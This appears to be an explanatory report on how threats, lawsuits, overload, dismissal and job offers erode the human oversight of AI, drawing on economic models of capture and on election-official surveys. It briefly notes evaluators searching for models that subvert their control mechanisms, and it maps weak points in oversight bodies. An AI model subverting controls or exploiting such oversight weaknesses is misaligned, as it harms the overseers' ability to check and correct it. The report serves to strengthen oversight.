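# How threats, burnout and staff losses weaken human oversight of AI, and how to guard against them

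## Listing who oversees AI and what could stop them

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people watch what an AI system does, judge whether something is going wrong, and step in when it is. For example, a senior radiologist at a hospital may audit an AI tool's scan readings. An AI company has a safety team that tests a model before release, and a government institute may test it again. Overseers are the people whose job is to check an AI system or its developer, and who can intervene, report or refuse approval. An oversight body is the regulator, institute, company team or watchdog group in which they work.

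People who oversee AI have employers, home addresses and limited energy, so others can threaten, sue, exhaust or dismiss them, or hire them away. This reduces oversight capacity, the amount of competent checking and intervention that a body can deliver, even though every law and procedure stays in place. For example, an agency can keep its full legal authority to order tests of a model but have no staff left who know how to run them.

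*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework from a 2025 interdisciplinary seminar, defines human oversight as deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. Somebody has to assign the job, train the person and give them a place in the organisation, so a colleague who happens to spot an error does not count. Monitoring means comparing the system's behaviour with a benchmark, such as a performance threshold or a legal standard. Interventions range from correcting one output to halting a process or retraining the system. Under this framework, oversight is effective if it makes harms fewer and milder, so a signed form is not enough to show that it works. The paper also warns against making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it.

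### The layers of oversight

The staff who watch a system in use are the overseers closest to it. Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants or assess credit, while the systems are running. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. Nearly all of these requirements concern what overseers know and which controls they can reach, and the article doesn't address the intimidation of overseers.

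Gaube and colleagues further divide the oversight of a deployed system. In their hospital example, a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient in real time. A system designer looks across many cases for a gradual decline in accuracy and may retrain the model. A compliance officer orders retraining based on patient reports where rules or contracts call for it.

Several groups check the developers of the most capable models. Company safety teams test models, write risk reports and run monitoring systems, and they are paid by the company they check. Embedded evaluators come from outside, but the AI company gives them staff-like access. Governments run testing institutes, including the UK's AI Security Institute and the American centre CAISSI (founded as the AI Safety Institute, later called CAISI), whose staffing has been unsettled. Regulators such as the European AI Office can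 demand information and impose penalties. Outside watchdogs, mostly nonprofits, academics and journalists, usually have neither inside access nor legal powers and rely on publicity. OpenAI has subpoenaed several of them.

These layers overlap. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on pilot risk assessments. It is also a partner of the UK institute and gives technical help to the European AI Office. If METR lost a handful of senior people, the loss would affect companies, a testing institute and a regulator.

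### Four conditions of effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that oversight is effective if and only if the overseer meets four conditions. Epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of the system, its current state, the possible interventions and their consequences. Causal power is the ability to influence the system in the ways that matter. Self-control means that overseers direct their own actions and keep their attention on the task. Fitting intentions means that they want to do what the role calls for. How much knowledge and power an overseer needs depends on the setting, so a routine that works in one place may be useless in another.

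An organisation's procedures can give overseers knowledge and power through training, log-ins, a stop button and a right to refuse approval. Self-control and intentions depend on the person, and fatigue and fear damage them. A reviewer at the end of a twelve-hour shift still has the log-in and the stop button but has stopped noticing things. An official whose family has been threatened knows as much as before and can still refuse approval, but may no longer want to.

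Fear could arguably be listed under either self-control or fitting intention. Someone who still wants to refuse approval but feels unable to has lost self-control, while someone who has come to prefer avoiding trouble has lost the fitting intention. This matters to a manager because having a colleague sign the decision may allow the first person to do the job well, but probably won't help the second.

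Losing self-control can also weaken an overseer's knowledge and power. Sterz and colleagues suggest that self-control often comes before both, but not the other way around. For example, an exhausted reviewer who skips the logs for three months ends up not knowing the system, though an auditor who read only the job description would find nothing wrong.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), an earlier paper by Faas and colleagues, connects the same conditions to job design. Stimulating work and some autonomy help people stay attentive, and satisfying work makes good intentions more likely. Job design helps much less when an overseer has a conflicting interest.

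### The terms given to embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluation is the newest layer, and companies and evaluators have published enough of its terms to show how many people it involves and what they may do. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. The team's six members have company hardware, desks and internal tools at roughly the level of Anthropic's own risk assessment staff, according to a Japanese account by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic withholds customer data, privileged legal communications and, in most cases, the architecture of its models. It says it withholds architecture because evaluators also work with other companies and a leak would be damaging, while architecture seldom bears on risk.

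The six work under an enforceable contract that separates them from the rest of METR. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but it also means that if one of the six falls ill or resigns, no colleague outside the team already knows the material.

Anthropic cannot veto what the METR team publishes. It can require redactions within categories it has defined in advance, and it decides what falls within them, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) also reported. METR may state publicly what access it had. Anthropic's other evaluators work under stricter terms, and those at the lowest of its three access tiers need the company's approval to publish anything.

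Formal rights are a poor guide to what reaches the public. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under older terms that let Anthropic veto the review or cut any part of it. Anthropic cut nothing, although the review was unflattering. As 春夏冬 recounts, the reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but attributed this mainly to the limits of the models' abilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards. Two weeks later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had a right to redact any non-public information from that report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and tell readers that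 evidence was missing. Readers have to take part of the reasoning on trust, so the judgement and steadiness of a few evaluators matter more.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. OpenAI can ask them to redact confidential information and to delay publication. Two of the four have described their own conditions at length.

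Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months inside OpenAI, looking for signs that models try to subvert the mechanisms meant to control them. Under terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes the fact another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can report that it declined.

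The other account, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, covers six weeks from early December. Transluce's staff have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). OpenAI approves each team member beforehand and decides any request for more access. Transluce may not publish anything about internal-only models. The complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disputes. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace. It says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

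Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that assessors would have employee-like access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objected that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx said that colleagues tell you what you are missing. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff it has not approved in advance. The dispute is about what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access, and OpenAI controls how much of it the assessors get.

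METR's team at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI total twelve people, few enough that one family illness or job offer could noticeably reduce their capacity. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) raised thin staffing as one of three objections a month before Anthropic published its terms. The others were that METR is too close to Anthropic socially (METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees) and that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority. The October terms partly address these concerns by allowing METR to publish over Anthropic's objection, but staffing is as thin as before and Anthropic's participation is still voluntary.

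Funding for evaluators is also unsettled. METR relies on donations, while Anthropic directly pays another of its evaluators, the consultancy Accenture. 春夏冬 reports that Anthropic would prefer a pooled fund or government money in the long run, but that neither exists.

### What pressure does to an overseer

Pressure on overseers can change their decisions, lower the quality of their work, or remove them from the job. An organization that watches for only one of these effects will miss the others, because each has different signs.

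A changed decision is the hardest effect to see. The overseer approves something they would have refused, or drops a finding, and the file shows an ordinary judgement. When people leave lawful work undone because they fear the consequences, this is usually called a chilling effect, but decisions can also change without fear or threats. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR acknowledged that its work depends on good relationships with companies and that this had affected the design of its assessment, including a "silent exit option" for participants. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, since most bodies under similar pressure probably don't report it.

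Lower quality means that the overseer still decides honestly but checks less and notices less. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) provide some of the little direct evidence in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*. They followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months, while the tutors reviewed an AI assistant's conversations with 159 students and commented on at least five conversations a week. The tutors disliked the repetition and could not tell whether their comments changed anything. For most of the term the comments changed nothing, because the lecturer used them to update the model only once. A filter for choosing conversations and a way to share comments with other tutors both helped, but the tutors still doubted their impact. Motivation became a problem even though nobody was threatening them and they found the load mostly tolerable. However,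 the study describes how the work felt, and the step from boredom to missed errors is an inference. An oversight body can test this on its own staff by having a second person re-check a sample of cases.

Removal covers dismissal, resignation, illness, a better-paid job and the loss of access. It appears in personnel records, often without the reason. A whole organisation can also be removed at once. Mowshowitz relays a report by the news outlet The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined. The sale would have made an outside assessor part of the company it was assessing.

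One event can have all of these effects in turn. A lawsuit may lead a watchdog's director to soften a report, then take up time needed for the next one, and finally cause the first report's author to leave for less stressful work.

### A table of roles and pressures

For each of the six roles, the table gives the effect to look for first under each of six pressures. These entries are initial guesses based on the nature of each job, and anyone who knows a particular oversight body should expect to change some of them.

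| Role | Threats | Legal pressure | Disturbing material | Overload | Dismissal or loss of access | Better offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff watching a system in use | Decision | Little | Quality, if they review user content | Quality | Decision, removal | Little |
| Company safety team | Little | Decision, through confidentiality duties | Quality | Quality | Decision, removal | Removal |
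| Embedded evaluators | Not known | Decision, through contract terms | Depends on the subject tested | Quality | Decision, removal | Removal |
| Government testing institute | Decision | Little | Depends on the subject tested | Quality | Removal | Removal |
| Regulator | Decision, removal | Decision, quality | Little | Quality | Decision, removal | Decision, removal |
| Outside watchdog | Decision, removal | Decision, quality | Depends on the subject tested | Quality | Removal, through loss of funding | Removal |

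Anyone using the table for a real body would replace each entry with facts: how many people hold the role, whether the pressure has occurred in the past year, and who could take over within a week. For METR's team at Anthropic, the overload cell would list six people and no cleared substitute. The legal pressure cell would list an enforceable contract and Anthropic's final word on what falls into the redaction categories. The cell for loss of access would show that the arrangement is voluntary on Anthropic's side. The threats cell should read "not known", which is different from "none". It shouldn't be left blank, because a blank tends to become "none" when somebody copies the table into a slide.

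### Where the evidence comes from

There is little direct evidence on how pressure affects AI overseers. Faas and colleagues note that most research on overseers' work consists of short laboratory studies, conducted outside people's everyday jobs. Embedded teams are too new and too small for reliable statistics. In a team of six, one resignation in a year gives a departure rate of 17 per cent, and two give a rate of 33 per cent.

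Oversight bodies appear to attract hostile attention. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security has pointed out that overseers can be targets. In a security update, METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public AI models in March 2026 and probed its systems in May. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. Both incidents concerned METR's computers, so we can learn little from them about how its staff would respond to a threat at home.

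The useful evidence has to come from similar occupations. Election offices are the nearest comparison for threats, because election officials certify technical results that angry people dispute, and researchers have surveyed them and counted their departures over several elections. But a county election official is a named local figure, while an evaluator inside an AI company often is not. Content moderators review large amounts of violent and sexual material for technology companies. Some testers of AI models do similar work, though moderators often have worse pay and less say over what they do. Regulatory agencies have long experience of budget cuts, political dismissals and losing experts to industry. Their staff have a legal status that doesn't depend on any one company's goodwill, whereas METR's six people at Anthropic work under a contract.

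## Judging when a threat will change a decision

Whether a threat changes an official's decision depends on what the official expects to suffer for refusing and what they would lose by giving in. Economists have modelled this choice for politicians, judges and utility regulators since the early 2000s. The models are simple and don't cover AI, but they can help an oversight body work out which of its decisions are vulnerable to threats and what kind of support would help an overseer resist them.

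*Capture by Threat* (Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2003) examines how harassment influences policymakers, whereas most earlier economic work on political influence looked only at rewards such as bribes and campaign contributions. The policymaker in the model is honest and able, and wants to be re-elected. Conditions change at random, and the best policy changes with them. When there is no hostile group, the wish for re-election is enough to produce the good policy every time. When a group can harass the policymaker, the good policy wins only under some conditions, and needed reforms may be delayed. A bad decision is therefore weak evidence that an official is corrupt or incompetent.

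Dal Bó and Di Tella conclude that the public should want harassment to cost more and public office to be worth more to its holder. They add that voters may be wise to ignore bad press about a politician's private life, presumably because a smear that voters ignore is useless as a threat.

### The condition for yielding

Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella (2006), in *Plata o Plomo?*, added bribes to the model and asked who would want the official's job. The title means "silver or lead?", the choice between a bribe and a bullet that Colombian drug cartels gave judges and other officials. In the model, the punishment can be anything that leaves the official worse off, such as a lawsuit or a smear campaign.

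The model has two stages. In the first, people choose between public office and a private job. A person of ability *a* earns *a* in the private sector, so they apply for office if *a* is at most *V*, the payoff they expect from holding it. The recruiter can see how able the applicants are and appoints the best one, whose ability is therefore *V*. In the second stage, a pressure group offers the official a bribe and threatens a punishment. The official yields if

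w + b − c ≥ w − p.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| a | A person's ability, which equals their private-sector wage |
| V | The payoff a person expects from public office |
| π | The value to the group of the resources the official can hand over |
| w | The official's fixed wage |
| b | The bribe, which the official gets only by yielding |
| p | The harm from the punishment, which the official suffers only by refusing |
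| c | The official's cost of yielding: guilt, the effort of secrecy, the risk of being caught |
| γ | The probability that the official is able to yield at all |
| β, ρ | How expensive it is for the group to deliver bribes (β) and punishment (ρ) |

The left side is the official's payoff from yielding and the right side is the payoff from refusing. The wage is on both sides and cancels out, which leaves b + p ≥ c. The official yields if the bribe (b) and the punishment (p) together are at least as large as the cost of yielding (c).

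The model assumes that officials fully believe the threat. In practice they are usually unsure, so p becomes the probability of punishment times its harm. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose nobody offers a bribe and an overseer sees a 0.3 chance of a punishment that would do 200 units of harm. Yielding would do the overseer 50 units of harm. The expected harm of refusing is 0.3 × 200 = 60, so the overseer yields. If the employer promises a lawyer, an indemnity and home security, and these cut the harm of punishment to 150, the expected harm falls to 45 and the overseer refuses, even though punishment is just as likely.

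With the harm still at 200, the overseer would also hold firm if its probability fell below 0.25, or if they stood to lose more than 60 by yielding, perhaps because a colleague would notice the altered finding. But the reduced threat is only slightly too weak to make the overseer yield. If someone adds a job offer worth 10, the total rises to 55 and the overseer yields again. An organization whose security staff track threats while its personnel staff track job offers could miss this combination.

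Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, and overseers act on their own estimates, which may be far from the security team's. A manager can still ask overseers privately what they think would happen to them if they refused, and how they would cope.

### Why cheaper threats put able people off

To spend as little as possible, the group sets the bribe and the punishment to add up to exactly c. It pays the bribe only if the official yields, and carries out the punishment only if the official can't yield, perhaps because a superior or a journalist is watching, or because the official is incorruptible. Each extra unit of bribery or punishment costs the group more than the last, so it uses some of both, in the mix that costs least. If thugs or corrupt courts cost less to hire, punishment becomes cheaper (ρ falls), and the group threatens more and bribes less.

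An official who refuses gets w − p. An official who yields gets w + b − c, which also equals w − p because the group sets b equal to c − p. The expected payoff of office under an active group is therefore V = w − p, and nobody whose ability exceeds V applies. When punishment gets cheaper, p rises and V falls, so the most able of the former applicants stay in their private jobs. Some groups that used to find influence too expensive also become active, and the payoff of the officials they approach falls from w to w − p.

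The table below illustrates this with invented numbers. The wage is 100, the cost of yielding is 50, and the official is able to yield half the time. A bribe of b costs the group b², and a punishment of p costs it ρ × p².

| | Bribe | Threatened punishment | Ability of the person appointed | Smallest prize worth pursuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bribes only | 50 | 0 | 100 | 2,500 |
| Threats at ρ = 1 | 25 | 25 | 75 | 1,250 |
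| Cheaper threats, ρ = 0.25 | 10 | 40 | 60 | 500 |

People who pressure officials offer smaller bribes when threats are cheaper, so a lack of suspicious payments doesn't show that officials are free of pressure. Dal Bó and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why US politics involves so little money compared with what is at stake.

The last column shows why discretion matters: the group leaves an official alone if the official controls less than the smallest prize worth pursuing. In the bottom row, cutting the prize from 600 to 400 would stop the group from approaching the official and bring the ability of the person appointed back up to 100. However, Dal Bó and colleagues acknowledge that able people may also like having discretion, which the model leaves out.

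They also describe how the problem could reinforce itself. Less able officials may enforce the law badly, which makes threats easier to make and deters the next round of able applicants. A temporary crackdown on threats could then bring a lasting improvement. This is possible in their mathematical model, but they cite no country as evidence.

### Threats that nobody has to carry out

In June 2002 the FARC, Colombia's main guerrilla group, told 463 of the country's 1,098 mayors to resign and threatened kidnappings and killings. Two months later, two mayors were dead and 222 of the 463 (48 per cent) had resigned, according to the press report that Dal Bó and colleagues cite. León Valencia, a former guerrilla who had become a political analyst, called the tactic cheap and efficient. We don't know how many would have resigned anyway, but it is hard to think of another reason for so many resignations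 in two months.

A group doesn't have to carry out a threat that works, so a count of attacks understates the influence of threats. In the model, the group punishes only the officials who don't yield. Suppose it threatens 100 officials in each of two regions. In the first region, 90 yield and the group attacks the other 10. In the second, 40 yield and it attacks the other 60. A count of attacks would make the second region look six times worse, although the group changed less than half as many decisions there.

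A year without attacks on an oversight body's staff can therefore mean either that nobody threatened them or that they gave in to every threat. To tell which, the body has to record threats as well as attacks, and keep drafts so that someone can check whether staff softened their findings after a threat.

Threats can also be far more common than attacks. Dal Bó and colleagues report one count in which 1,600 of Colombia's 4,500 judges had received death threats, and an association of judicial employees put the share closer to half. When judicial employees went on strike in 1989, they asked for bulletproof vests, armoured cars and metal detectors (a lower p in the model) rather than better pay (a higher w).

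### Complaints and lobbying as milder threats

Far more regulators face complaints from firms than death threats. In *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, Leaver (2007) modelled a regulator who wants both to make the right decision and to look competent. The regulator can be tough or generous towards a firm, and should be tough only if the firm's costs are low. The firm knows whether its costs are low or high, but the regulator has only imperfect evidence, though abler regulators have better evidence. Future employers or professional peers judge the regulator's ability from whatever becomes public. The firm protests when a tough decision is wrong, and keeps quiet about generous decisions whether they are right or wrong.

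Suppose, again with invented numbers, that able regulators are right 90 per cent of the time, less able ones are right 60 per cent of the time, and the two are equally common. If all of them follow their evidence, an outsider will put the chance that a regulator is able at 60 per cent after a correct tough decision and 20 per cent after a mistaken one. After a generous decision the estimate stays at 50 per cent, because the outsider never learns whether the decision was right. An able regulator who is tough can therefore expect an average estimate of 56 per cent (0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 20), which is higher than the 50 per cent that follows a generous decision. A less able regulator who is tough can expect only 44 per cent.

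Less able regulators who care enough about their reputation will therefore sometimes make generous decisions even when their own evidence points the other way. They won't always do this, because then every tough decision would prove ability and they would want to be tough again. The bias disappears if outsiders learn about generous mistakes as well as tough ones, or if they never learn which decisions were right.

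Leaver tested the idea on the state commissions that regulate electricity prices in the United States. Commissioners with short terms are closer to their next job, so they should worry more about their reputation. If fear of complaints shapes their decisions, longer terms should lead to more of the price reviews that companies dislike, which are those held when a company's costs are falling. If bribery shapes their decisions, longer terms should lead to fewer of these reviews, because the company and the commissioner have more time to build a corrupt relationship.

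In data on 99 companies in 39 states from 1982 to 1990, longer terms were associated with more reviews. Moving from a five-year to a six-year term raised the probability of a review in a given year by about 6 percentage points on average. The increase was about 12 points for companies whose costs fell most steeply and zero for those whose costs rose most steeply. An extra year was also associated with household bills about $20 a year lower. The version Leaver published in 2009 reached the same conclusion.

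These results are strong evidence against the simple bribery explanation and weaker evidence for fear of complaints. Commissioners with longer terms also have more experience, which could make them more willing to open a review. Leaver replies that reviews dropped as soon as states shortened the terms, before any commissioner could have lost experience. Another weakness is that the records don't consistently show whether the commission or the company asked for a review, so Leaver had to rely on statistical controls.

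The Cicero Institute's *Squawking & Capture* raises the broader objection that the regulated firm may itself be the audience the regulator wants to impress. The firm can later hire commissioners or damage their professional standing, and the largest firms can complain the loudest and also offer the most. Fear of complaints and capture by industry are then hard to tell apart.

Companies can also deter a regulator before it makes a decision. Acs and Coglianese (2022), in *Influence by Intimidation*, argue that lobbying works partly as a warning, because a firm that keeps spending on lobbyists shows that it has the money and the will to fight the agency later in Congress, the White House or the courts.

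Acs and Coglianese compared the rules that 69 US federal agencies proposed between 2008 and 2014 with the amount of business lobbying each agency faced. According to The Regulatory Review's *Business Intimidation in the Rulemaking Process*, a one standard deviation increase in lobbying (a typical-sized difference in the data) was associated with 25 per cent fewer proposed rules. The pattern also held for rules that agencies classed as significant.

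They then looked at business comments on rules that agencies had already proposed. If the businesses opposing a rule had spent heavily on lobbying the agency beforehand, the agency was nearly certain to withdraw it. Older lobbying seemed to matter less, perhaps because the agency can learn little from it about whether the firm is still ready to fight.

Acs and Coglianese found that agencies proposed fewer rules when lobbying increased. This is a correlation, and some lobbyists may have convinced an agency that its rule was a bad one. But firms probably lobby hardest when they expect a new rule, which should make lobbying and proposals rise together. There is usually no public record of a rule that an agency never proposes. An AI oversight body could show its own board such cases by keeping a list of the tests and investigations it considered and dropped, with the reasons.

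### Higher pay and more attacks

In the 2006 model, higher pay attracts abler people but doesn't make them harder to sway once in office, because they receive the same wage whether or not they give in. Raising pay is a common suggestion for helping officials resist pressure, and Pulejo and Querubín (2023), in *Plata y Plomo*, tested its effect in Italian towns where organised crime tries to influence public contracts.

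Italian law ties the pay of local politicians to population. At 5,000 residents, a mayor's pay jumps by 28.6 per cent, and the pay of the other members of the town's executive more than triples. Towns just above and below that threshold are otherwise much alike, so comparing them shows what the extra pay does. To measure violence, Pulejo and Querubín used news reports of 3,051 threats and attacks against public officials from 2014 to 2020, gathered by Avviso Pubblico, an Italian NGO. They attributed 2,464 of these incidents to criminal groups.

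The American Economic Association's *Curbing the influence of criminals on public officials* (2026) reports that, in the final version of the study, executives in towns just above the 5,000-resident line were 6.3 percentage points more likely to be targeted than those just below it. For comparison, only about 8 per cent of the executives elected after 2011 ever experienced an attack. Attacks on ordinary councillors, who get no raise at that line, didn't increase. A few other rules also change there, including the experience required of a town's auditors, but Pulejo and Querubín ran several checks and found these unlikely to explain the result.

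The better-paid executives were probably attacked because they were giving criminals less. Fewer of their contracts were priced just below the values that trigger stricter checks, they invited more firms to bid, and the winning firms subcontracted less of the public works. The raise doesn't seem to have attracted a different kind of mayor. Pulejo and Querubín found no clear differences in age, education or professional background, and mayors already in office changed their practices after the raise.

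This suggests that officials have more to lose by yielding when they are better paid, perhaps because a scandal would do them more harm. The finding fits the model's account of how threats and bribes affect people already in office. It gives less support to the idea that making office more rewarding attracts abler people, although the study varied only pay and not the level of threat. The model also predicts the rise in attacks, since criminals punish refusals and officials refused more often.

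There are limits to what pay can do. Pulejo and Querubín report that the effects faded after three years. Most of the Italian attacks were also meant to frighten. About a tenth were shootings or physical assaults, and there was one killing in seven years. Dal Bó and colleagues point out that where officials expect to be killed, the necessary wage could be so high that limiting what the threats can achieve makes more sense.

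An oversight body should therefore pay for staff protection when it raises salaries. If staff then receive more threats, that doesn't prove the raise was a mistake, because they may be refusing more often.

### How far the models fit AI oversight

The official in the 2006 model personally controls something valuable. A regulator who can fine an AI company or block a product is in nearly the same position. METR's team at Anthropic is not, because it cannot stop a release, and a threat against it could only change what the public and the company's leadership learn. A radiologist correcting one AI-written report controls even less. A body deciding whom to protect first should therefore consider how much each person could concede alone, which may have little to do with rank. Sharing a decision among several people gives outsiders less reason to threaten any one of them.

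Confidentiality lowers c, because part of c is the risk of being caught yielding. If only a handful of cleared colleagues have seen the evidence, few people can notice that an embedded evaluator has softened a finding. Having a second cleared person repeat some of the tests would raise the risk of being caught.

Leaver's model fits evaluators of AI companies better than it fits most other overseers. The company knows its own systems best, has a strong incentive to dispute an unfavourable finding, and may have the right to redact evidence the evaluators would need to defend themselves. The evaluators also work for short periods. Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI lasted four months, and Transluce's lasted six weeks. If Leaver is right about short terms, fear of criticism should strongly influence such teams, especially if they hope to be invited back or to work for an AI company later. However,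 an outside contractor differs from a commissioner whose term is fixed by law, and Leaver's evidence comes from electricity regulation in the 1980s.

AI evaluators also face criticism from the other side. Gyges complained that METR was too close to Anthropic, and an AI system that fails in public can expose a lenient evaluation. Both pressures should reduce the bias towards generosity. Leaver recommends strengthening this balance by supporting groups with opposing interests and by publishing independent audits that credit good decisions as well as exposing mistakes. For AI, an auditor could recheck a sample of favourable evaluations each year and publish what the evaluators missed.

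The models fit worst on motives. They assume a group that wants something specific, can see whether the official has complied, and stops once it gets what it wants. A company in a legal dispute with a watchdog may behave like that, but a crowd of angry strangers online may want nothing that an overseer could deliver, and nobody can call it off. If the harassment continues whatever the overseer decides, giving in gains the overseer nothing, because p is subtracted from both sides of the yielding condition and cancels out, just as the wage does.

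The harassment still makes the job worse, so V falls, fewer people apply and some staff leave. AI tools that make harassment easier would add to this. In the model, a less able person usually fills the gap, and the post stays empty only if threats become so easy to make that holding office is worth less than nothing. But few people can test advanced AI systems, and AI companies compete for them, so some posts may stay empty under much milder pressure. A body facing this kind of harassment should expect resignations and vacancies before altered findings.

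## Measuring threats and departures: what US election offices show

We know more about pressure on US election officials than about pressure on most other public servants. The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute in New York, has surveyed local officials about threats since 2021, and political scientists have recorded who ran elections in more than 6,000 counties and towns at every general election since 2000. The surveys show that many officials face threats, and the records show that more officials are leaving, but it is much harder to show that they leave because of the threats. An AI oversight body that measures pressure on its own staff will have the same difficulty and far fewer people to count.

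### The Brennan Center's figures

In the Brennan Center's *Local Election Officials Survey 2026* (2026), 32 per cent of local officials reported threats, harassment or abuse because of their job. Researchers invited 8,760 officials by email and received 834 responses between 27 January and 26 February 2026. They weighted the responses by region and jurisdiction size, and put the margin of error at 3 percentage points.

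The Center defined these terms separately, in pop-up messages. A threat is an explicit or implicit expression of intent to harm someone or the people around them. Harassment is persistent, uninvited behaviour that causes distress or fear, such as stalking. Abuse covers comments, gestures and actions that demean or humiliate. The 32 per cent therefore includes officials who experienced only insults. In its analysis of the results, *Survey Finds Election Officials Remain Concerned About Safety, Lack of Government Support* (2026), the Center reported that 14 per cent had received threats. Of those officials, 65 per cent had received them in person, most often at the office, which is about 9 per cent of all officials. *Protecting Those Who Protect Our Elections* (Henry, 2026) mistakenly applied the 65 per cent to all officials, which makes threats in person look about seven times as common as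 they were.

The Center also asked what officials feared. Fifty-two per cent worried about the safety of their colleagues, 23 per cent about an assault at home or at work, and 45 per cent about politically motivated investigations. More officials feared such an investigation than had experienced threats, harassment or abuse, and questions about violence alone would not have revealed this fear.

The Brennan Center's *Local Election Officials Survey 2025* (2025) put the share of officials reporting threats, harassment or abuse at 38 per cent, based on 858 responses. The drop to 32 per cent in 2026 is probably more than sampling error, since the margin on the difference between two surveys of this size is about 4.5 points. But the job did not necessarily become safer. The 2025 survey ran in April and May, about six months after a presidential election, while the 2026 survey ran long before the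 midterms. Fear of politically motivated investigations barely moved from its 2025 level of 46 per cent. The Center also reweighted its 2024 results, partly to fix an error, and this shifted them by up to 4 points. A trend of a few points can therefore depend on how researchers weight the answers.

### Who is missing from the surveys

Only 9.5 per cent of the invited officials answered in 2026. The margin of error accounts for chance but not for differences between the people who answered and the 90 per cent who didn't. If 20 per cent of the non-respondents had experienced threats, harassment or abuse, the true figure for everyone on the list would be about 21 per cent; if 45 per cent had, it would be about 44 per cent. Weighting by region and size corrects this only if non-respondents resemble respondents from the same kind of place. We don't know whether the survey overstates or understates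 the figure, because officials who have received threats may be keen to report them or may be wary of a link in a stranger's email.

*Today's Election Administration Landscape* (Gronke, Manson and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher response rate, 21.2 per cent, for a 2024 survey for the Elections & Voting Information Center (EVIC), an academic research centre in Portland, Oregon. Officials could answer on paper or online, and 659 of the 3,105 contacted responded.

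Neither survey reaches people who have already left, who are the people an employer most needs to hear from. Suppose that 40 of 100 officials have ever received threats, and that 20 of those 40 resign and newcomers replace them. Over the next year, ten more officials receive a first threat. In the next survey, 30 officials report having been threatened, so the share has fallen from 40 to 30 per cent even though ten more people received threats and 20 experienced officials left. Asking only about the past year would reduce this problem, but it would still leave out anyone who resigned before the survey.

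Portland State University's *Declining Job Satisfaction Among Local Election Administrators* reports that job satisfaction among officials in the largest jurisdictions fell by nearly 20 points between 2020 and 2022, then recovered almost completely by 2024. During those four years, nearly half of the large jurisdictions changed their chief election official, so some of the recovery may have come from unhappy officials leaving and new ones arriving.

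The wording of the questions also changes the results a great deal. About 30 per cent of officials in the 2024 EVIC survey reported threats, more than twice the Brennan Center's share in 2026. We can't attribute so wide a gap to a calmer year without knowing how each group of respondents understood the question. Even summaries of the same EVIC survey differ, with Gronke and colleagues putting harassment at over a third of officials and Issue One's *Turning the Tide on Turnover* putting it at about 60 per cent, presumably because they distinguished insults from harassment differently. An oversight body should use the same definitions in every survey.

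Counts of threats also show an employer little about how threats affect the work. *Bless his heart... he thought all we did was push a button (2026)*, a paper on election workers and their technology, notes that the Brennan Center's figures leave unclear how officials react to digital threats. The EVIC survey partly answers this. Thirty per cent of officials had reduced their contact with the public in response to threats and harassment, 42 per cent had changed policies or procedures, and 14 per cent had considered leaving. The 42 per cent is hard to interpret because it could include both sensible precautions, such as installing a locked door, and chilling effects, such as no longer enforcing an unpopular rule.

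Nearly half of the officials in the EVIC survey knew a colleague who had left over safety concerns. Many of them may have been thinking of the same person, so the figure doesn't show how many officials left. If one well-known clerk resigns, fifty acquaintances in other offices could all truthfully answer yes.

### Reports from the November 2026 midterms

The Brennan Center's 2026 survey closed more than eight months before the midterm elections, so it missed the period when pressure was likely to be highest. In mid-October, Votebeat's *More than 100 suspicious letters sent to election officials* (2026) described letters sent to people and groups across the country. Officials in Louisiana and Oklahoma received letters containing white powder. The headline slightly overstates the number sent to election officials, because the recipients included at least one US senator and a polling organisation.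 On 15 October, the FBI (2026) published a notice asking people to report threats against election workers, a term it defined to include volunteers and vendors.

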